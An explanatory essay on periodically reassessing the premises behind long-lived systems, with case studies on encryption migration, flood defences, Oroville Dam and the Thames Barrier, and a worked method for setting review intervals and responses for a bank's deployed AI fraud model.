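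Security teams can agree that a premise has failed and still disagree about what to do. OpenAI also expected AI to find many more flaws, but its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left deadlines open by default because complicated flaws might take longer to repair. Anthropic allows less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, since it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The case for short deadlines has become stronger since OpenAI published its policy in June 2025, because duplicate reports are evidence that flaws don't stay secret for long. Nobody has yet published figures on how many vendors can meet a 30-day limit.

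### Replacing encryption before it fails

The most widely used methods for agreeing on secret keys over the Internet rely on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them, but nobody is known to have built one. People can only guess when this premise will fail, whereas the date on which the Unix clock overflows is known.

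Waiting for the first demonstration would not work here. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a capable machine exists, so the failure will also expose messages from years earlier. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If x is the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists, an organisation is in trouble if

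x + y > z.

Suppose x is 10, y is 7 and z is 12. The organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year 7, and that message must stay secret until year 17. The quantum computer arrives in year 12, so the margin is 12 − 17, or minus five years. Every message sent under the old encryption from year 2 onwards will become readable too early.

Governments have started to set dates for the move to post-quantum encryption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes a US order of 22 June 2026 that covers the federal government's most important systems. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* gives the timetable for the other federal systems, and Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives the European date.

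| Deadline | What has to be finished |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A US government pilot migration |
| 2030 | Migration of critical infrastructure in the EU |
| End of 2030 | New methods of agreeing keys in the most important US federal systems |
| End of 2031 | New digital signatures in the same systems |
| 2035 | Full migration of US federal agencies |

Digital signatures prove who sent something and that nobody has altered it. Recording them now doesn't help an adversary in the same way, because forging one requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. That may be why signatures have a later deadline.

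Under Mosca's inequality, an agency that finishes migrating at the end of 2030 and whose messages must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no capable quantum computer exists before the end of 2040. An earlier US goal was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, which would have moved that date to 2045. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that even 2031 was "too late. Way too late", because adversaries are already collecting data. Techzine reports that Microsoft expects to be able to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such forecasts, and a scalable machine may not be able to break encryption at first. But if a machine that can break encryption exists by 2029, a migration that ends in 2030 is too late even for data that must stay secret for only a day.

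Replacing everything immediately is risky because a new method can fail too. SIKE was still a candidate for the new US standards in 2022 when two researchers at KU Leuven broke it in 62 minutes, without a quantum computer. An organisation that had switched to SIKE alone to guard against future quantum computers would have lost its protection against existing computers. Hasty changes can also introduce programming errors or cut off older equipment, and an organisation that chooses badly has to pay for a second migration.

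The objection was stronger before 2024, when the US standards body NIST approved its first three post-quantum standards. These rest on the premise that nobody will find a fast solution to the new mathematical problems, and researchers have had less time to test this premise than the one behind the old methods. Organisations can reduce the risk by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both, but this requires more computing and more complicated software.

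Engineers can make encryption methods easier to replace. Infosecurity Magazine describes "crypto-agility", in which applications call a shared layer of software to encrypt data and a central policy determines the method. If a method fails, engineers change the policy instead of every application. This design relies on a new premise, that the shared layer is secure, and a mistake there would affect every application at once.

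The remaining risk justifies migrating in a sensible order, but not delaying the most urgent systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST has advised federal agencies on which systems to migrate first. The bank could use Mosca's inequality to set its own order. Suppose it expects a capable quantum computer in 12 years and needs four years to migrate. Card numbers that expire within four years have a margin of 12 − (4 + 4) = 4 years. Customers' identity details may have to stay secret for 30 years, which gives a margin of 12 − (30 + 4) = −22 years. Even an instant migration wouldn't protect the details that adversaries have already recorded, but each month of delay lets them record more, so the bank should start with the connections that carry identity details.

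## What dams and flood defences show about periodic reassessment

A flood wall or a dam can stay in use for a century, so its owners have long had to check it at regular intervals. The results depend on what they check. Engineers periodically checked Oroville Dam in California for almost 50 years without discovering that a basic premise about the rock was false. The agency that looks after London's flood defences measures whether its premises still hold, and has already changed its plans because of a review.

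### Design floods and stationarity

Engineers decide how high to build a flood wall by estimating how often the water will reach each level. A "100-year flood" is one that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. Few rivers have records long enough to show directly how large that flood is. Hydrologists therefore fit a probability distribution to the highest flow of each recorded year and extrapolate, which works only if future years resemble the recorded ones.

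Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, call this premise stationarity, the idea that natural systems fluctuate "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Under stationarity, floods can vary greatly from year to year, but the chance of a flood of a given size stays the same. Milly and colleagues argue that climate change has made the premise untenable. They object that planners still rely on it when investing in water infrastructure, which costs the world over half a trillion dollars a year and lasts for decades.

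Suppose a wall protects a town against the 100-year flood. The chance of at least one flood of that size within 30 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

If that flood has become a 25-year flood, the chance is

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%.

The wall is as high and as strong as before, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with it. The town might not notice the change from its own floods either. Even at the new rate, there is a 29% chance of no such flood in 30 years, and only a 34% chance of two or more.

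Some hydrologists replied that a stationary model can still be the better choice. Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby argued in 2015 that a model in which the risk changes gives less certain results, because more quantities have to be estimated from the same short record. They thought such a model worthwhile only if there is good reason to believe in a particular trend. Rivers also have wet and dry periods that last for decades, so an apparent trend may later reverse.

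A simplified example shows when they are right. Suppose a river's highest flow each year averages 1,000 cubic metres per second, with a standard deviation of 200, and that the record covers 40 years. Hydrologists want to predict the average 30 years after the record ends, which is 50 years after its midpoint. If they fit a straight-line trend, the typical error in its slope is

200 × √(12 / 40³) ≈ 2.7 cubic metres per second per year,

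which grows to about 137 over 50 years. If they ignore the trend, their error is 50 times the true trend. With a true trend of 1 per year they would be wrong by 50, so the stationary model is better. With a true trend of 5 they would be wrong by 250, so the trend model is better. But nobody knows the true trend.

The reply is convincing about what people can learn from one river's record, but that record isn't the only evidence. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which is a reason to expect heavier downpours in many places, although floods also depend on snow and soil. The two possible mistakes also differ in severity, since a wall that is too high wastes money and one that is too low can kill people. A town could therefore reasonably use a stationary estimate, add a safety margin, and record stationarity as a premise to check. This is closer to Milly and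 colleagues' position than the slogans suggest. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, they think models should bring observations together but "can never replace them".

### US rainfall standards

American engineers who design storm drains and culverts look up heavy rainfall in an atlas from the government agency NOAA. The atlas gives the chance that a certain amount of rain will fall at a certain place within a certain time, such as six hours. Until recently it "assumed a stationary climate", according to NOAA's *Update to U.S. Precipitation Frequency Standards Now Accounts for Climate Trends* (2024).

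Some of the estimates were also very old. The Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Atlas* reported in 2020 that engineers in five northwestern states were still using figures from 1961. NOAA updates the current edition, Atlas 14, region by region, usually when the states and agencies that use it pay for a new study. Updates can raise or lower the estimates. A National Weather Service map of the inland Northwest shows that the estimate for 100-year rainfall over six hours is higher in Atlas 14 than in an older atlas in some areas and lower in others.

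The next edition, Atlas 15, is meant to replace the premise of stationarity for the whole country. In September 2024 NOAA released a pilot for Montana in two volumes, one based on trends in past observations and the other using climate models to estimate future rainfall. WaterISAC's *NOAA's Atlas 15 Update Moving Ahead to Update US Precipitation Estimates* describes the same two volumes for the full edition, with trends up to 2100. But Smith (2025) notes in conference slides that the full edition will "at this time" have only one volume, presumably the one based on observations. If so, engineers will have a better estimate of today's rainfall, but anyone building a culvert to last 50 years will still have to make an assumption about rainfall in the 2070s.

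NOAA planned to publish Atlas 15 in stages during 2026 and 2027, after a public review. It was also still completing the old edition, Atlas 14. The *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) lists that edition's East Coast volume, which NOAA began in July 2022, as unfinished in May 2026. Replacing a national standard can therefore take years, even after people agree that its premise is false.

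### The Oroville spillways

Oroville Dam is the tallest in the United States, at 770 feet (235 metres). California's Department of Water Resources completed it in 1968. When the lake is too full, operators open gates and release water down the main spillway, a concrete chute over 3,000 feet long. If the lake keeps rising, water flows over the emergency spillway, which is a long, low concrete wall, and down a natural hillside. Unless another source is cited, the following account comes from the Independent Forensic Team (2018), six specialists who investigated the accident.

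On the morning of 7 February 2017, operators were increasing the flow down the chute to 52,500 cubic feet per second when part of its concrete slab broke away. The chute had carried three times as much in 1997. The team concluded that water had probably forced its way through cracks and joints and lifted the slab. The current then dug out the weak rock underneath and tore away more concrete.

Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage. When the gates reopened, managers limited the flow, partly because debris in the river threatened to flood the power station. The lake kept rising, and on 11 February it flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water was never more than 1.6 feet deep, and the flow was less than 4% of the capacity given in a 1970 report. But the water eroded the hillside so quickly that the authorities feared the wall would fail and ordered about 188,000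 people to leave.

People had believed both spillways stood on good rock. A 1962 geological report had described deep, irregular weathering, but the main spillway designer reportedly had little contact with the geologists. When builders found weak rock under the chute, supervisors relaxed the foundation requirements and didn't lengthen the steel anchors that held the slab down. They also enlarged the drainpipes beneath the slab. The pipes stuck up into the concrete, so the slab was about half as thick above them, and cracks appeared there within a month. The premise about the rock was false from the start, and the owner had evidence against it on file throughout.

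During the first large release, in 1969, so much water poured out of the drains that engineers called it "mystifying but probably not dangerous as the chute is anchored". They suggested asking the designers, but the Independent Forensic Team found no record that anyone did. After that, people treated the cracks and drain water as normal, and the concrete repairs of 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013 as routine maintenance.

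The owner and two regulators, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), inspected the dam regularly. From 1973, outside consultants also reviewed it about every five years. These reviews tended to focus on what had changed since the previous one, so they missed a fault that had been there from the beginning.

Reviewers also relied on each other's conclusions. FERC's own panel, appointed after the accident, reported in *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) that parts of the consultants' reviews were "merely updates of existing information". Consultants had described the rock under the chute as competent or excellent, although a map from the chute's construction showed a wide band of weak rock where the chute later failed.

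The best chance to correct the mistake came in 2005, when environmental groups questioned the safety of the emergency spillway. The owner's staff replied in a memo that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The borehole records attached to the memo contradicted this, but FERC apparently did not notice. In 2009 the owner studied how much of the hillside might wash away and assumed that three to four feet of loose material covered solid rock, although a table in the same study listed weathered rock down to 36.5 feet. In 2014 a group of experts considered a failure of the chute much like the one that occurred, but ruled it out. They believed the rock would resist erosion, and they were looking for failures that would release the whole lake.

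During the emergency, the owner's geologists and dam engineers went back to the original records and within days were warning against using the emergency spillway. The records contained the information they needed and did not take long to read. A routine review might not have reached the same conclusion, because the geologists and engineers had just seen a huge hole in the chute and knew what to look for.

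Managers decided to protect the power station instead. On the evening of 10 February they reduced the flow down the chute, although the river was already falling and the danger to the power station was diminishing. People who had been involved were surprised when the investigators later pointed this out.

### Inspection and reassessment

The Independent Forensic Team thought more frequent inspections would probably not have prevented the accident at Oroville, because inspectors already knew about the cracks and the drain water. An inspection checks a structure's condition and whether it has changed, while a reassessment examines whether the reasons for believing the structure safe are sound.

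| Observation | Question for an inspection | Question for a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks run along the drains | Have they grown since the last visit? | Why did they form there, and how thick is the slab above a drain? |
| Water pours out of the drains | Is this the usual amount? | Did the designers expect this amount? |
| The concrete has patches | Are the patches intact? | Why does the concrete keep breaking? |
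| The hillside looks solid | Has it changed? | What did the boreholes show? |
| The emergency spillway has never failed | Is the wall damaged? | Has water ever flowed over it? |

A reassessment can also take account of what engineers have learned since construction. The investigators compared the chute with 110 others from the same period and found most of its design ordinary for the time. About 8% of the others also had drains that stuck up into the slab, though none to the same extent. Since then, engineers have begun routinely putting watertight seals in the joints and have recognised that fast water hitting a raised edge can be forced under a slab. So a premise that the chute met good engineering practice would have become obsolete even if its concrete had never aged.

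The team recommended periodic reviews of the original design, construction and later performance of every part of a dam. Reviewers should have complete records and the right expertise, and should not rely mainly on earlier reviews. Where a feature differs from current practice, they should ask whether the difference is dangerous. If they can't tell, they should ask whether the possible harm justifies further study. The team also wanted them to consider accidents in which the dam still holds back the lake, because one such accident forced 188,000 people to leave their homes.

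Better measurements might have helped too. Hendron and colleagues offer another explanation for the slab's failure, which they consider at least as plausible as the team's. Water may have slowly washed away the soil underneath until the slab sank a few inches that day and the current caught its edge. If so, systematic records of how much water came out of the drains, and how cloudy it was, might have given some warning, though they admit that it would have been difficult to connect such records with a coming failure. Somebody would also have had to doubt the foundation before thinking the drain water worth measuring.

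### What changed after Oroville

Before *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), FERC's rules on independent safety inspections had not changed substantially since 1981. Outside consultants still examine a dam every five years, but they now alternate between two kinds of review. A periodic inspection covers the dam's performance over the previous five years. A comprehensive assessment, which FERC staff called a "deep dive into every aspect of a project", also covers the basis of the design, the original calculations and the construction history, and includes a risk analysis. The owner must show that the consultants have the right expertise for that dam.

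FERC argues that problems won't remain undiscovered for longer, because reviews are still five years apart. That holds for damage that either kind of review would find, but the periodic inspection is narrower than the old five-year review, so a false premise may now go unexamined for up to ten years, until the next comprehensive assessment. At Oroville the longer wait would have been no loss, because none of the old reviews examined the chute's design and construction in detail.

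The rule applies only to hydroelectric projects that FERC licenses. State agencies regulate the vast majority of American dams, and the forensic team found that most of these agencies still relied mainly on physical inspections. Oroville's owner went further than the rule requires in one respect by starting to plan a review of the whole complex in the year of the accident, as California Water News Daily's *Additional findings released in Lake Oroville Spillways incident* (2018) reported. It is too early to judge the new assessments because the first ten-year cycle under the rule doesn't end until 2032.

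### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

England's Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It covers the walls, embankments and gates that protect about 1.4 million people in London and along the estuary from high tides. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that has operated since 1982.

The barrier's designers allowed for the sea to rise by about 8 millimetres a year until 2030, or 38 centimetres in total, but it has risen more slowly. At 4 millimetres a year, the same allowance would last until about 2078. When the agency reassessed the barrier for the plan, it concluded that the barrier could protect London until about 2070. So a reassessment can also show that a premise was too pessimistic, and here it saved the country from replacing the barrier decades too early.

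The plan has ten indicators, including the average sea level, the height of storm surges, peak river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how many people and buildings are at risk. An inspection would cover only the condition of the defences. Most of the other indicators show whether the planners' assumptions still hold. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

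Each date in the plan is an estimate of when the sea will reach a certain level, minus the time needed to build. If the sea rises faster than expected, the dates become earlier. In the 2023 update, which followed the first ten-year review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. With higher walls, the barrier can stay open during more moderately high tides, which leaves time for maintenance. The agency also wants to decide by about 2040 how to replace or improve the barrier by 2070.

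Measured sea level rose only a few centimetres over ten years, which could hardly have justified a 15-year change by itself. The reviewers also needed new projections and a better understanding of how often the barrier would have to close. People still have to make the decision, but the indicators give them a fixed occasion and fresh evidence for it.

### Adaptation pathways and their difficulties

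Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a general method for plans of this kind in 2013. It grew partly out of Dewar's assumption-based planning and uses the same signposts and hedging actions. Planners first work out each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They then draw a map, like that of an underground railway, showing which measures could follow which. A measure that looks cheap now may turn out to be a dead end, for example if a wall's foundations are too weak for builders to raise it any further.

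Suppose a coastal town has three options, with these invented tipping points.

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | At 5 mm a year | At 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present wall | 30 cm | 60 years | 30 years |
| Higher wall | 70 cm | 140 years | 70 years |
| Tidal barrier | 150 cm | 300 years | 150 years |

The town can choose its next step without knowing how fast the sea will rise. It can raise the wall, keep some land free for a barrier, and wait. This is cheaper than building the barrier now and safer than assuming the town will never need it.

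However, if the town needs 20 years to plan and build the barrier, the sea will rise by another 10 centimetres in that time at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one. The town must therefore make its decision by the time the rise reaches 60 centimetres at the slower rate, or 50 at the faster one. So even a decision point defined by sea level depends on a premise about how fast the sea is rising.

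Checking that premise takes a long time because wind and air pressure also change the average sea level from year to year. If these changes are typically 3 centimetres, the town needs about 12 years of measurements to distinguish a rise of 5 millimetres a year from one of 10. A sensible plan would be to use 50 centimetres as the decision point and begin with the cheap steps, such as surveys and design, so that the town loses little if the sea turns out to be rising slowly.

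Floods and storms are even harder to interpret than the average sea level. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, which engineers think is about the most it can close in a year without maintenance suffering. Most of those closures were due to high river flows rather than high tides, and the barrier closed only a handful of times in the next few winters. If 50 closures had been an automatic trigger, one wet winter would have started a huge project, but waiting for several such winters in a row may mean starting too late.

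Keeping options open also costs money and needs political support for decades. A council that has reserved land for a future barrier will face constant pressure to allow houses on it, and each new house makes the barrier more necessary and harder to build. The plan can't bind the politicians who will be in office when the sea level reaches the decision point.

Finally, planners can choose indicators only for premises they know about. If Oroville's owner had written such a plan in 1970, it would probably have tracked rainfall, the lake level and the number of people living downstream, but not erosion below the emergency spillway, because everyone thought the rock there was sound. The full review every ten years is therefore also a chance to search for premises the indicators don't cover, and the reviewers should start from the original evidence rather than the previous review.

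## How often to reassess a deployed AI system and what to do with the result

People who run an AI system need a way to decide how often to reassess it. Engineers can review a flood defence every five or ten years because rivers and seas change slowly, but the provider of a language model can replace it overnight, and thieves can change their habits within a month. The people who run the system also need to know beforehand what they could do if a premise proves false.

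### Calendar reviews and reviews triggered by events

The bank could reassess its AI systems on fixed dates, or whenever an event might have made a premise false. The main kinds of event follow, with invented examples.

| Event | Example | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement crosses a limit | Average referrals rise above the alert limit of 710 | The fraud rate and the number of reviewers |
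| A new model version | The provider replaces the model behind the customer assistant | The assistant's results on the bank's own tests |
| A new group of users | The bank issues cards to teenagers | Which payments are normal for them, and how soon they report fraud |
| A new rule | The law requires banks to explain every blocked payment | Whether reviewers still reach each payment within two hours |

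If a premise fails the day after an annual review, a bank that relies only on scheduled reviews will keep using it for another year. An event can prompt a review the same day, and reviewers can use the event to decide where to start.

But nobody sets a limit for a premise that isn't in the register. An alarm can also break without anyone noticing, because a working alarm is silent too when no limit has been crossed. And a system can change a great deal through small changes that don't individually trigger a review. Suppose the bank doesn't require a review for changes that affect fewer than 2% of payments. Twenty such changes could together affect almost 40% of payments.

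A calendar review happens even if nobody has noticed anything. The reviewers can search for missing premises, test each alarm with data that should set it off, and add up the small changes since the last review. But they can't do all this every week, so the bank still needs event reviews for failures that would be expensive within days.

The people who know about an event are often not the ones who would order a review. For example, the card product manager knows months ahead that the bank will issue cards to teenagers. The bank could add a question to its approval form for new products about whether the product affects any premise in the register. If the bank rents a model, it may not hear about a change to the model at all. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports the law firm Polsinelli's warning that vendors can switch the underlying model under a contract that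 predates the new model's capabilities. The firm recommends contract terms that require vendors to give notice of material changes.

### Deriving a review interval

Suppose that a full reassessment costs c, that premises fail at an average rate of λ a year, and that each failure costs L a year until the bank discovers it. If the bank reviews the model every T years, the reviews cost c/T a year. A failure is equally likely at any time between two reviews, so it stays undiscovered for T/2 years on average and costs LT/2. The total cost per year is therefore

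C(T) = c/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The cost is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−c/T² + λL/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(λL)).

For the fraud model, suppose a review costs £20,000, a premise fails every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and a failure costs £1 million a year, which is close to the £3,000 a day that the bank expects to lose if AI agents start making many of its payments. The best interval between reviews is then √(40,000/500,000) = 0.28 years, or about 3.4 months.

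| Interval | Reviews per year | Undiscovered failures per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £240,000 | £20,800 | £260,800 |
| 3 months | £80,000 | £62,500 | £142,500 |
| 6 months | £40,000 | £125,000 | £165,000 |
| 12 months | £20,000 | £250,000 | £270,000 |

The lowest possible total is about £141,400, so rounding to a quarterly review costs the bank almost nothing extra. Rough estimates are good enough because the total changes little when the interval is somewhat off. If premises fail four times as often as the bank thinks, it should review twice as often, but staying at 3.4 months costs only 25% more than the best interval would.

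The calculation so far assumes that a review finds every failure. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding a given failure, the failure goes undiscovered for one extra interval on average, or 1.5T instead of 0.5T. The best interval becomes √(c/(1.5λL)) = 0.16 years, or about two months.

This result depends on why the reviews miss failures. At Oroville, reviewers relied on earlier reviews and kept missing the same weak rock. If the bank's reviewers would find half of all failures at the first attempt and never find the other half, reviewing more often would do nothing about the failures they miss. Only the failures they can find affect the choice of interval, so λ falls to 0.25 and the best interval rises to 4.8 months. A bank whose reviews miss half of the failures should therefore find out why before it changes the interval. More reviews will help if the reviewers are rushed, but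 if they share a false belief, the bank needs different reviewers.

### Where the formula's premises fail

Among other things, the formula assumes that premises fail independently and at a steady rate. But one event can make several premises false at once, as Covid did in hospitals. Other premises, such as the one about the Unix clock, have a known end date. The bank should put known end dates in a diary and hold an extra review after any large shock.

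The formula also applies the full rate of loss from the first day of a failure. Many failures build up gradually, for example as more customers start shopping through agents. If the rate of loss grows steadily from zero to £1 million a year over the first year, the best interval is about six months. Ariane 5, by contrast, broke up so soon after launch that no interval between reviews would have helped.

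The formula also assumes that nobody discovers a failure between reviews. If alarms and complaints reveal 80% of failures immediately, the calendar reviews have to find only the remaining 0.1 failures a year, and the best interval is 7.6 months. Good event reviews therefore let the bank hold fewer calendar reviews. But the bank can't tell from the alarms which failures they miss, so it has to compare how many failures each kind of review discovers. It can't do this if it almost stops holding calendar reviews.

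The failure rate, λ, is the hardest number to estimate. If the bank has discovered two failures in four years, the best guess is 0.5 a year, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.06 and 1.8. The best interval between reviews would then be between about two and ten months. The count also omits undiscovered failures, so it makes sense to start with a short interval and lengthen it if several reviews find nothing. Even then, someone should occasionally plant a false premise in the documents to see whether the reviewers notice.

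### What NIST found about monitoring

The bank has no accepted standard to use instead of this calculation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in how people monitor AI after release. NIST published the report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from federal agencies, companies and universities. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by subject and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The questions for the bank in this table are invented.

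| Category | NIST's question | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the model still refer 80% of frauds? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does it score every payment in time? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do reviewers understand why it referred a payment? |
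| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can thieves work out which payments it lets through? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | May the bank still use all of this customer data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does it leave some groups without a working card? |

Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Some said it was unclear what to measure, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. On timing, the report contains only questions. Participants wanted to know how often to monitor and whether to do it on a schedule or in response to events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A paper in the review raised the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation and when evaluations should stop.

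Rao and colleagues did not measure how common these difficulties are. They asked participants to name gaps and barriers, so people who were satisfied with their monitoring had little to contribute. They also worked from notes, because nobody recorded the workshops. Still, the workshops are fairly good evidence that no accepted rule on timing existed in mid-2025, because someone among 200 specialists would probably have mentioned it.

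None of the six categories specifically covers premises. Monitoring functionality comes closest, but a system can keep working as intended after what it was intended to do no longer makes sense. For example, the model could keep referring 80% of frauds after the bank has cut its review team and many of the referrals go unexamined.

### What regulators require

Some operators have less freedom to choose how they reassess a system, because a law or a supervisor expects them to monitor it. The rules for AI in the European Union and for medical devices and banks in the United States differ in how far they require anyone to check premises as well as performance.

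Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose job applicants and those that banks use to score borrowers. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's model would probably not count as high-risk.

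The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main duties for these systems. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

It is less clear whether the monitoring duty has been delayed too. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the original proposal delayed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, is in a later chapter. The tracker lists the duty as having applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. If this is right, the duty has little effect for now, because it has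 providers check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. Providers would still be wise to start collecting data, since they can't reconstruct missing records later.

Article 72 is mainly about performance, but it covers some premises indirectly because the requirements a system must keep meeting include those in Article 10. Article 10 requires developers to state their assumptions about what the training data represent and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. A provider who checks this properly will ask whether the data still resemble that setting. No similar requirement covers a premise such as the number of human reviewers, unless the provider has identified it as a risk.

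The European Union also added a duty that would have fit the Ariane case. If a company makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider had clearly specified that the system should not be made high-risk.

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device instead. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan for an AI device should describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's terms without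 applying again.

These plans are optional, and they mainly control performance after a change. The manufacturer has to show that the retrained model passes its tests and that the test data represent the intended patients, which checks one important premise. But the plan does not require a manufacturer that leaves its model unchanged to check whether patients or hospitals have changed. It still has to handle complaints and report serious injuries, but these are late signs of a false premise. The plan also rests on the premise that the manufacturer has foreseen which changes it will need.

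American bank supervisors have come closest to describing obsolete premises. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It warns that a bank can end up using a model outside the environment it was designed for "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes". It also says that somebody should have the authority to restrict a model's use. A page by the software vendor ContrarianAI, *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*, quotes the guidance as calling for a review of each model "at least annually".

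The supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no annual minimum for validation. The frequency depends on the model and how the bank uses it. Under it, validators should assess a model's assumptions, and monitoring should account for changes in products, clients, markets and the relevance of the data. The text also mentions the risk that several models depend on the same assumption. A bank that followed the new guidance would check premises as well as performance.

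However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, says that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would cover the fraud model but not the customer assistant.

The interval formula partly supports dropping the annual minimum. If a review costs £20,000, reviewing annually is cheapest only when λL is £40,000 a year. The fraud model's λL is £500,000, so it needs more frequent reviews, while a model that predicts how many leaflets a branch will need could go years without one. But λ and L are the bank's own estimates, and managers who want to save money can easily persuade themselves that both are small. A fixed minimum limits the damage from that mistake, so a bank has good reason to keep one voluntarily for its important models.

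In November 2026, the OCC's guidance for bank examiners covered generative and agentic AI for the first time, under the name "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). Performance monitoring is one of its 16 components. Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the guidance creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners now have a list of things to ask about a bank's AI agents, but the bank still decides how often to check those things itself.

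### Retrain, restrict, fall back or retire

When a review finds a false premise, people who work on machine learning tend to think of retraining first. Retraining is a good choice if the system's job is the same, the change in the world is likely to last, and there are enough recent examples with correct answers. For example, the bank could retrain its model after thieves stop testing cards with small purchases. Retraining won't help if the bank has too few reviewers. It also produces a new model with new premises, so the bank has to test it like any other new version.

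A small correction sometimes works as well and takes a day. For example, if text-message reminders have halved the share of defendants who miss their court dates, the court could halve every rate that its pretrial tool predicts. Bank supervisors call this an overlay. It works only while the error follows a simple pattern, and somebody has to remember to remove it when the model changes.

Restricting the system makes sense if the premise has failed for only some of its uses and the operator can tell which ones. If AI agents make many of the payments on travel sites but hardly any elsewhere, the bank could stop the model from blocking travel payments automatically and send the suspicious ones to reviewers, while the model continues to handle all other payments. The bank would first have to check that the reviewers have time for the extra work.

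The bank can also return to an earlier method, such as fixed rules or human judgement. This is the quickest way to stop the harm when nobody knows what went wrong. But the fallback has premises too, and they may be older than the ones that failed. If the bank's fixed rules date from 2019, they may work worse than the 2024 model. Staff also forget how to work without the system, so the bank should practise switching to the fallback about once a year. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported in October that American regulators were asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems.

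The bank will often combine these measures. Suppose a failure costs £3,000 a day and retraining takes 90 days, including the 60-day wait for fraud reports. If the bank only retrains, it loses £270,000 over those 90 days. If it also imposes a restriction that prevents two-thirds of the loss and costs £500 a day in extra reviews, the remaining losses and the reviews together cost £135,000.

Retiring the system is right if the premise is essential and nothing the operator can afford will make it true again. Organisations tend to put this off because they have already spent money on the system and the staff who work on it believe in it. It helps to agree beforehand on a result that would lead to retirement. The owner also has to find out who else uses the system's output. If the bank's credit department has quietly been using fraud scores to set card limits, switching off the fraud model will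 disrupt that process too.

### When retraining teaches the wrong lesson

A model's past decisions affect the records used to train its successor. Suppose the fraud model blocks 1,000 payments by AI agents in a month, of which 50 are frauds. Of the 950 genuine customers, 300 complain and the rest pay some other way. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud unless someone complains, it will label 700 of the 1,000 as fraud. The retrained model will learn a fraud rate of 70% for such payments, when the true rate is 5%. It will then block even more of them, so the bank will have fewer completed payments that could reveal the error.

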